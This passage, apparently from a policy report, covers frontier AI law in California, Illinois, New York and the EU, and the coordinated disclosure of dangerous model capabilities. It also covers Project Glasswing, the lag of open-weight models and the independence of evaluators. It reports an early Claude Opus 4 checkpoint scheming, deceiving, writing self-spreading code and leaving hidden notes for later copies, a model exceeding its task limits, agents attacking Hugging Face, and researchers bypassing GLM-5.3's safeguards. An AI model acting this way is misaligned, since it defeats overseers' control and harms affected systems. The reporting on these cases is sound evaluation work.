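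Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

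The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, take no copies and sign a confidentiality agreement. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy too, so the auditor may see information that the state does not.

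This is a substantial improvement on California's approach, in which nobody outside the company routinely sees what it has cut. The audit is still limited, because it checks compliance with the Act, including whether the developer followed its own framework, and a developer can fully follow a framework that is weak.

The date when Illinois developers must start publishing transparency reports is slightly unclear. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm McDermott wrote before the Governor signed the bill, gives January 2028. The Act sets that date for frameworks and audits, but its subsection on transparency reports has no start date, and the Act as a whole takes effect in January 2027. A cautious developer would publish from 2027, which would take little extra work because California already requires nearly the same report. The Illinois Act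 also calls for risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would let software compare them across companies.

New York and Illinois both require large developers to file a statement of the company's ownership and contacts, which identifies who is responsible for a model but does not cover how dangerous it is. New York's text sets a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file, as did an earlier version of the Illinois bill.

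More states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists such bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU AI Act applies its strictest documentation rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, so officials can learn of a model before its training ends.

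Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that does not sign must satisfy the Act another way.

Signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, they must explain why they consider the risks acceptable, what safety margins they have left, and under what conditions their justification would no longer hold. The report also includes test results and samples of the model's answers. It should therefore give the AI Office a much better idea of a developer's limits than the biology results in the Claude Mythos 5.2 card gave the public.

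The developer must provide the report by the time it places the model on the EU market. The AI Office can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one if it believes the developer is acting in good faith. Signatories may redact the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it, not to protect trade secrets.

Article 78 of the Act makes this degree of openness more acceptable to companies. It requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. They may request only what they strictly need, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. There are exceptions, for example for criminal proceedings and the exchange of information between authorities. Article 78 does not stop the developer from publishing its own report.

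The public receives less. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the Code, they publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive details. The necessity condition leaves much room to dispute whether a summary must be published.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

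| | What the public gets | What officials get in confidence | Deadline for serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Safety framework; transparency report by deployment | Summaries of risk from internal use | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE) | Safety framework; transparency report by deployment | Summaries of risk from internal use | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
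| Illinois (SB 315) | Safety framework; transparency report by deployment; redacted audit | Summaries of risk from internal use | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU (AI Act and Code) | Training-content summary; sometimes a summary of the Model Report | Full Model Report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### One model in California and the EU

Suppose a Californian company with $10 billion in revenue has signed the EU Code and trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its staff start using Heron on 1 March 2027. On 3 May the company gives access to twenty companies, two of them German, which use Heron for ordinary work under confidentiality agreements. Anyone can use the model from 5 July. The company sends California its summaries every three months, most recently on 26 February.

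| Event | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use, 1 March | The public learns nothing about Heron. The state receives a summary of any internal risk assessment by 26 May | The Commission already knows about Heron because of the computing threshold, but the Model Report is not yet due |
| Early customers, 3 May | The public gets the transparency report | The AI Office gets the Model Report, or an interim version first. The public gets the training-content summary |
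| General release, 5 July | A new report is due only if Heron has changed substantially | The AI Office gets an updated report if the developer's risk assessment has materially changed |

Early access counts as deployment in California because the developer has made Heron available to third parties for use. The law has no minimum number of customers and no exception for confidentiality agreements, so the developer has to publish in May even if it hoped to keep Heron secret until July. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners would also count, because the partners used it to secure their own software.

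The transparency report could instead wait until July if the twenty companies have access mainly to evaluate Heron or help develop it, because SB 53 does not count access given for that "primary purpose" as deployment. Pilot programmes can be hard to classify. If a bank uses Heron for its daily work and also sends the developer a weekly list of faults, its main purpose is probably use, regardless of the contract's wording. Illinois adds research to the excluded purposes, so giving a university laboratory early access might count as deployment in California but not in Illinois.

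In the EU, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use in the course of business, even free of charge. Supplying the two German customers probably meets this definition. If all twenty companies were American, the Model Report could wait until July, two months after the Californian transparency report became available to readers in Europe. The EU Act also excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it has no "primary purpose" test to separate a trial from ordinary use.

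Under the Californian dates, staff use Heron for nine weeks before the developer has to publish anything about it. The confidential summary for state officials may arrive on 26 May, more than three weeks after the public report, although it is meant to warn them about risks inside the company. If the developer never gave Heron to a third party, it would never have to publish a transparency report.

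### The Carnegie study

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November, is about California's choices in applying SB 53. It is meant mainly to guide the state, not to assess the law's first year. In a "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify their claims. The state still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents.

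Singer and colleagues recommend that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They consider SB 53 a critical first step and expect further laws.

The text of SB 53 supports their first two concerns. The law gives the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries but no explicit power to test a model or inspect the unredacted documents. California has so far done more to establish trust than to provide for verification. The law's definition of a critical safety incident also leaves out most near misses, which would be among the most useful evidence for preventing a disaster.

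Several contributors to the report have since joined organisations with an interest in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic; Michael Chen, another writer, is at the Office of Emergency Services; and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. They finished their work on the report before they moved, and its recommendations hardly favour the companies.

It is too early to tell whether SB 53 has made anyone safer. The summaries of internal risk are confidential, and the state's first anonymised report on incidents is not due until 2027. Outsiders can count transparency reports in the meantime, but they cannot see whether officials learned anything useful from the confidential summaries.

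### xAI's suit over training data

Since 1 January 2026, a separate Californian law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI that is publicly available in the state to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator may learn from such a summary where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but that AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

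xAI asked a federal court to block enforcement. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), it argued that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protections. Developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data, and the value of that work depends partly on rivals not knowing what they found. Under US law a trade secret can be property, and the Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation. If publication destroys the secret, xAI reasoned, California has taken its property. The company also claimed that AB 2013 was too vague and violated its freedom of speech.

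Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law on 5 March. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that he accepted that xAI could sue, because California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found the trade-secret claim too abstract, because xAI had to show that the particular information it would have to publish was a trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

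This seems right on the evidence the court had. The exact proportions in a data mixture may well be a trade secret, but a statement that the mixture includes public websites collected over a certain period probably is not. A company that wants to prove more can ask the court to seal its evidence, so it doesn't have to make the secret public to defend it.

The ruling on AB 2013 is provisional. The judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which it needed to do to stop enforcement while the case continued. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not declare the law constitutional.

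xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting the law in July. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its argument that courts should apply a relaxed free-speech standard when a law requires accurate information about a commercial product. At the hearing on 18 November the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Judges' questions are only a rough guide to their votes, and Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November.

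A win for xAI would not necessarily endanger SB 53. AB 2013 has no general exception for trade secrets, while SB 53 lets developers redact them, so a company would find it harder to argue that SB 53 destroys its property. The free-speech argument could be a greater threat to both laws, because both require companies to publish statements they might prefer not to make.

### When a test result could move a share price

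Developers with publicly traded shares have another reason to be careful with unpublished test results. Under US securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A test showing that the next model costs half as much to run could be material, as could a safety failure that delays a launch by six months. Whether a result is material depends on the company. Many model results would hardly affect the value of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, because it earns most of its money from advertising, but the same results could be crucial to a company that sells little besides AI models.

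An employee who trades the company's shares because of a confidential evaluation result that is material to the company risks committing insider trading. So does an evaluator who trades after agreeing to keep the result secret, or a friend who trades on a tip from either. The rules on securities fraud also cover shares in private companies, which many AI employees own. A result can also be material to another company, for example if a model finds serious flaws in a security vendor's main product.

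Regulation FD, a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, limits what a listed company may tell selected investors. A company that deliberately gives material information to a stock analyst must publish it at the same time, and one that does so by accident must publish it promptly. The rule does not normally prevent a developer from sharing a draft system card with METR or a government institute, because it covers disclosures to market professionals and to shareholders who are likely to trade, and exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential.

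Listed companies can usually wait until a model is ready before publishing material results, unless a specific rule requires disclosure sooner. When they publish, they must not leave out facts if the omission would mislead investors. A system card can therefore create legal risk under securities law as well as SB 53, particularly if it describes good results in detail and leaves out a serious bad one.

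Anthropic had filed its S-1 by November 2026, but the filing does not show that its shares had begun trading. The filing's most notable known statement about model risk is the admission that the company had met its AI research threshold.

Investors who buy shares under an S-1 can sue the company over a material misstatement or omission in it, generally without proving that the company intended to deceive them. In a large share sale, the damages could be far greater than the $1 million maximum under SB 53, which also excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith. Anthropic therefore had a stronger financial reason to be frank about the threshold in the S-1 than in the system card.

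## What responsible disclosure means for a dangerous capability

A developer can comply with all of these laws and still not know whom to warn when a new model turns out to be dangerous. Many people in AI look for an answer in software security, where researchers practise coordinated (or responsible) disclosure by telling those who can fix a flaw before they tell the public. This works well for software flaws, but dangerous capabilities are harder to fix.

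### How it works in software

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially written message lets its sender read files on the computer of anyone who opens it in a popular email program. Coordinated disclosure then has five steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the program's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maker confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
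3. The maker writes a fix and checks that it does not break anything else.
4. Meanwhile, a deadline runs from the first report. Ninety days is a common default, though the researcher may allow more time if the fix is nearly ready, or less if attackers are already using the flaw.
5. The maker sends out the update and the researcher publishes the details. If the maker misses the deadline, the researcher normally publishes anyway.

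Without a deadline for publication, a company could keep a flaw quiet by ignoring the person who found it. Publication gives users a reason to install the update and lets other programmers look for the same mistake in their own code.

Publication also helps attackers, who can target people who have not yet installed the fix. AI has made such attacks cheaper, so waiting a month to install an update is riskier than it used to be. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic gave a small model from the Chinese company Z.ai public information about two known flaws, one of them in the Chrome browser. The model combined them into an exploit (a working method of attack) in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention.

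### Flaws and capabilities

Discussions of AI disclosure often run together three things that need different responses.

| What someone has found | Example | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a model | GPT-3.5 revealed personal data from its training | The model's developer, and others whose models share the flaw | Retrain the model or add a filter |
| A flaw that a model finds in other software | A way to crash computers that run OpenBSD, an operating system | The people who maintain that software | Issue an update |
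| A capability of the model | Building exploits without human help | The developer, other developers, governments and everyone who might be attacked | Restrict access and prepare defences |

The GPT-3.5 case fits the software process well. OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025) describes how outside researchers asked the model to repeat certain words a thousand times, and how it eventually produced nonsense mixed with parts of real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. The researchers worked with OpenAI to make sure the flaw was fixed before telling the public.

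No single developer controls a dangerous capability. Anthropic can restrict access to Claude, but not to the models its competitors are training, some of which will probably gain the same abilities. Developers also have no patch for a capability. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who gets past the safeguards or steals the weights can still use the ability. There are also far too many people at risk to warn them all privately.

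A researcher who finds a software flaw can give the maker a deadline by choosing when to publish. With a dangerous capability, the time to prepare runs out when someone releases a comparable model without good safeguards, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen.

The comparison with software works best for hacking. Defenders can use a model that is good at finding flaws to list many of them, and most will be in software whose owner can issue a patch. A model that is good at designing pathogens gives defenders no such list. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, but a public warning might itself be an information hazard.

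### Two proposals and what came of them

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for outsiders to report flaws in AI models. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) explains that, at the time, users who found a flaw either emailed the developer and often heard nothing more, or posted it on social media. Longpre and colleagues wanted a standard report form with rules of good conduct, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a centre that would pass reports to every affected company and track the response.

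The centre matters because flaws in AI often transfer from one system to another. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's, so a report to one developer can leave the rest exposed. But sharing the report through the centre would give a dozen companies instructions for an attack that most had not yet blocked, and any of them could leak them.

Part of this system now exists. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a free website developed with 49 experts from 32 organisations. A user fills in at least six fields, and the site identifies which developers, security bodies and incident databases should see the report. In July 2026 it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few of those recipients. A month later, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper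 and Gleave, 2026) reported that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) addresses the harder problem of disclosing the capability itself. A capability is "dual-use" here if it could seriously threaten public safety but might also help defenders. The paper proposes that whoever finds such a capability report it to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and send the serious ones to defenders, who could be government agencies, AI companies or private firms such as makers of synthetic DNA. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public finds out.

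One of their imagined cases closely resembles what happened two years later. In it, a company finds partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, and the US cybersecurity agency checks the result. The company tightens its security and works with the government to use the model to find and patch flaws. A year later a hostile country has a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

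O'Brien and colleagues also explained why companies might not report. Companies fear that officials will leak their secrets, and some tests carry legal risks. For example, a tester who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information may have committed a crime. In addition, no government office was clearly responsible for receiving voluntary reports.

The United States has adopted only part of this proposal. President Trump revoked the executive order that had required companies to report some test results, but California now receives confidential risk summaries and protects staff who report violations. The federal government also tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But when the imagined case became real in April 2026, Anthropic did much of the coordinating itself. In *Claude Mythos #2*, thezvi writes that the company had warned the government,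 but that many senior officials had insisted no such model would appear and were surprised when it did.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had held back a model seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. The company published a research paper, some samples and a small version of the model, but not the full version. A news report from that month, quoted in the personal blog post *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026), gave the reason as "safety and security concerns". OpenAI worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others.

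OpenAI then released the model in stages, starting with a version that had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI shared larger versions with a few outside research groups, watched for misuse and worked on software to detect text generated by the model. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

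Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. The lack of visible harm supports that view less than it seems to, because the most capable version was unavailable for most of the period in which OpenAI was looking for misuse. But defenders could do little with the delay, because the people at risk were readers, and no software update can make readers better at spotting fake news. The detector was the closest equivalent to a patch, and it helped only people who ran it.

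OpenAI also had less control over the timing than it seemed. In August 2019, about six months after the announcement, two recent Brown University graduates published their own version of the full model, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI could still choose when to publish its own weights, but it could no longer prevent others from obtaining a model of that size.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

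Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview was much closer to coordinated disclosure, because the company gave the model to people who had something to fix. News of the model leaked in March 2026, and the system card, initially 244 pages long, followed on 7 April. According to hugobowne's summary, *Claude Mythos Preview*, it was the first card the company had published for a model it did not put on general sale.

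Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme for defenders on the same day. It named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

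Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws. It published details of some that the maintainers had already fixed:

- A flaw in OpenBSD, which has a reputation for being very secure, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. An attacker could crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.
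- Several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine when combined.

For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the text of a report. Recovering the text from the hash is practically impossible, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April. Until then, readers cannot tell whether a hash stands for a serious flaw, a trivial one or a mistake.

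The individual flaws went through ordinary coordinated disclosure, but Anthropic announced the capability publicly, so attackers and competitors learned of it at the same time as most defenders. Anthropic could hardly have kept it secret for long with around 50 organisations involved, and companies outside the programme also needed a reason to prepare. But the announcement confirmed to other developers that a model could have this capability, which may have encouraged some to pursue it.

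Anthropic later widened access. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations. In October the company opened a scheme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

### Promotion and favouritism

Some critics suspected that the restricted release was mostly promotion. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) reported Anthropic's reason for withholding the model with the caveat "whatever the truth of this claim". A company gains considerable prestige from owning a model too dangerous to sell, particularly when its biggest customers are asking to use it.

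The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two attempts to test the claim. AISLE, a company that does its own AI bug hunting, gave pieces of code from Anthropic's published examples to a range of other models. All eight models tested on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, found it. Results were mixed on the OpenBSD flaw, where one small model worked out the whole attack and another classified the code as safe. The security firm Vidoc reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts with Claude Opus 4.6, an older public model, but in none with GPT-5.4.

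These results show that Anthropic's published examples were not good evidence of a unique ability. However, AISLE had given the models the relevant code, so they did not have to search a whole operating system for it. In the FreeBSD case, Mythos Preview had also built a working attack. Only about 304 bytes of instructions would fit in one network request, so it split more than 1,000 bytes across 15 requests. None of the other models came up with that method, though AISLE says they suggested other workable ones. AISLE also has a commercial interest in showing that customers can do without Mythos.

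Part of the disagreement came from comparing different versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that some testers used an early version that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners had a much stronger version from April. GPT-5.5 came out that same month, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. Anthropic probably had the most capable hacking model in April, but its lead over other large American developers was brief.

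The complaint that the programme favoured large firms is harder to dismiss. Z.ai made it in August when announcing a competing model, GLM-5.3. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the company said that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. Z.ai was promoting its own product, but almost all the launch partners are very large companies. Three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and at least two others sell security products that the programme's model could improve.

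Anthropic reasonably argued that a few large partners can protect many users, because hundreds of millions of people get the update when Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw. This is much less true of specialised software, such as the program that controls a hospital's infusion pumps, because its maker may be a small company that nobody thought to invite. Access also came to depend on nationality. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that after the US export directive shut down Mythos 5 in June, the company restored it for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

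### How long a head start lasts

Defenders have a head start until attackers can get a similar model without effective safeguards. The usual way to estimate its length is to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by matching each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases.

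Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on hacking, but that its overall ability was closer to GPT-5.2's, which was released about six months earlier. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the overall lag at four to eight months, so four months is at the short end of these estimates.

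Four to seven months after 7 April is between 7 August and 7 November, and the actual date was near the beginning of that range. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. This suggests a release around 28 August, 143 days after the Glasswing announcement. In Anthropic's own tests on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can attack the software inside Chrome, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain.

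Defenders cannot spend all of this time looking for flaws, because software makers need time to fix them and users need time to install the updates. In the table, each fix is assumed to take the full 90 days of the common deadline, and installation another 30.

| Head start | Total days from 7 April | Days left to search, allowing for repair | Days left to search, allowing for repair and installation |
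|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 122 | 32 | 2 |
| Until GLM-5.3's planned release | 143 | 53 | 23 |
| Seven months | 214 | 124 | 94 |

Many repairs take much less than 90 days, so the actual situation was probably better than this, though a volunteer who receives 50 reports at once may take longer. The difference between a four-month lag and a seven-month lag matters far more than it first appears, because repair and installation take up most of the four months.

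The lag is only a rough guide to the head start, partly because AISI compared the open models with closed ones released before the big jump in April. The institute warns that its results do not predict how quickly open models will match Mythos Preview. Experts also found this hard to judge at the time. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, published in July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the following month.

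The length of the head start also depends on which ability one measures. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. If the danger is a model that can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network, the head start was at most about 111 days.

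Attackers do not always have to wait for an open model, because they might steal a closed one or get past its safeguards. They can also get more out of an older model by giving it better tools. Dennison said that in Semgrep's tests, the tools mattered more than the choice of model. AISI did not make a special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its estimate of the lag may be slightly too long.

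The harm is also delayed because an exploit is only one part of an attack. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a Firefox flaw that Epoch AI exploited with the help of GLM-5.3. To use the exploit, a criminal would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

Z.ai said it had added several layers of safeguards to GLM-5.3 and would offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so an independent replication would be useful. But AISI also says that, in general, users of open models can remove safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them.

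It is still unclear how much Project Glasswing achieved. Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open from the start, since little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3 came out. By the end of October, after a wave of critical flaws in widely used software known as "Black October", he was less sure that "fine" was the right word. The quiet September is weak evidence for his original view, because Glasswing partners had by then been finding and fixing flaws for five months. October is also hard to interpret, since many of the announcements may have come from defenders doing their job.

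Anthropic could most easily have improved the head start by sharing it sooner. The 150 organisations it invited in June had at most 87 days before GLM-5.3's planned release, less than the standard deadline for fixing a single flaw. If they had joined in April, they would have had 56 more days. Each extra organisation would have increased the risk of the model leaking or being misused, but that risk was probably worth taking for companies whose software runs hospitals or power stations.

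## What outside evaluators and employees may say

Evaluators and employees have usually promised the developer to keep information about an unreleased model confidential, but the promise has exceptions that depend largely on whom they are talking to.

### Three tests for a disclosure

An employee who finds that a filter against biological weapons has not worked for a month could tell an outside evaluator invited by the company, California's Attorney General, or a newspaper. Telling the evaluator would be an authorised disclosure, telling the Attorney General would be whistleblowing, and telling the newspaper would be a leak, even if the information were the same. The distinction depends on who receives the information, whether a protected channel exists, and what the employee reasonably believes is at stake.

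| | Who receives the information | Is there a protected channel? | What must the discloser believe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised disclosure | Someone the developer has approved for that information | Not needed, because the developer has given permission | Nothing in particular |
| Whistleblowing | An official, or a person inside the company whom the law names | Yes | Reasonably, that there is a serious danger or a breach of the law |
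| Leaking | Anyone else | No | The belief makes little legal difference |

Whistleblowers usually keep their protection if their belief was reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong. Leakers usually have no protection, even when their claims prove correct and the public may have good reason to be grateful to them.

### The terms of an evaluation

Evaluators nearly always rely on disclosure authorised by the developer, so the developer's terms largely determine how useful their reports are. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators of dangerous capabilities often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

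Some outside evaluators may only be able to send prompts to a finished product, while others may be able to examine the model's weights. Evaluators who can only send prompts may be testing the safeguards as much as the model. With the safeguards off, they can see what someone who stole the model could do with it. With access to the raw chain of thought, they can check it for signs that the model recognized a test. In a few days, evaluators can run ready-made tests but have little time to investigate unexpected results.

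A developer may ask for the right to correct an evaluator's mistakes, remove secrets, or approve the whole text. Only the right to approve lets it block a report, and it can mislead readers without using that right often. If four out of ten evaluations go badly and the developer blocks three of those four, six of the seven published reports are favourable. Readers then see a success rate of 86% instead of the true 60%.

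*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, describes a contract seen by Reuters that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company could count as confidential, so the clause may work much like a veto over publication, even if the contract doesn't call it one.

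Evaluators can have a conflict of interest even when they are unpaid, because they need the developer to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Developers choose their evaluators, so one that writes a harsh report may lose its next assignment even if no one threatens it.

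### METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute

METR has written the most about the terms it works under. According to its *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for assessing risks, though it accepts free access and tokens. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work as informal pilots and states that third-party evaluators need formal arrangements and commitments on access. To judge GPT-4's risks reliably, METR's predecessor would still have needed to test the final version and fine-tune the model itself.

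The terms have since improved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several companies' internal use of AI, and none of those companies had a right to approve the report. METR also tries to tell readers what is missing. For its evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions.

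A statement that METR reviewed a document can mean different things. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, it had the unredacted text, a draft of the company's internal review, written answers and interviews with key staff. It judged the redactions justified on balance. For the automated-research section of the February 2026 report, METR again used non-public evidence, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

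Evaluators also have to keep secrets well enough for developers to trust them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes physical security keys, a list of approved software, and controls that let researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to see. METR's *Updates* records that attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

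The UK AI Security Institute is a government body and does not depend on developers for money. When it was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, it said it would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions. It later said it would publish only selected results and withhold proprietary and security-sensitive information. The institute has still published unflattering findings, such as GPT-6 Astra's tendency to exceed the limits of its task in simulations. But a reader cannot infer much from its silence, because it may be protecting national security, a developer's secrets or its own future access to models, which developers mostly grant voluntarily.

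Anthropic itself published Apollo Research's best-known advice, in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo had assessed an early checkpoint of the model and advised Anthropic not to release that version, either to customers or inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. In tests, the model had tried to write self-spreading programs, invented legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

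Anthropic said that the checkpoint had a bug, which it had since fixed, and it released a later version, so it did not simply ignore Apollo's advice. But knowing that Apollo objected to an earlier version is less reassuring than knowing that it had tested the fix, because only the same tests on the released model could show whether the fix dealt with everything that worried Apollo.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the advice, which gave journalists an obvious headline. The case also shows how much the public's knowledge depended on Anthropic's choice to publish it.

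### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited in outside investigators after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research and joined them as a contractor. The three took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

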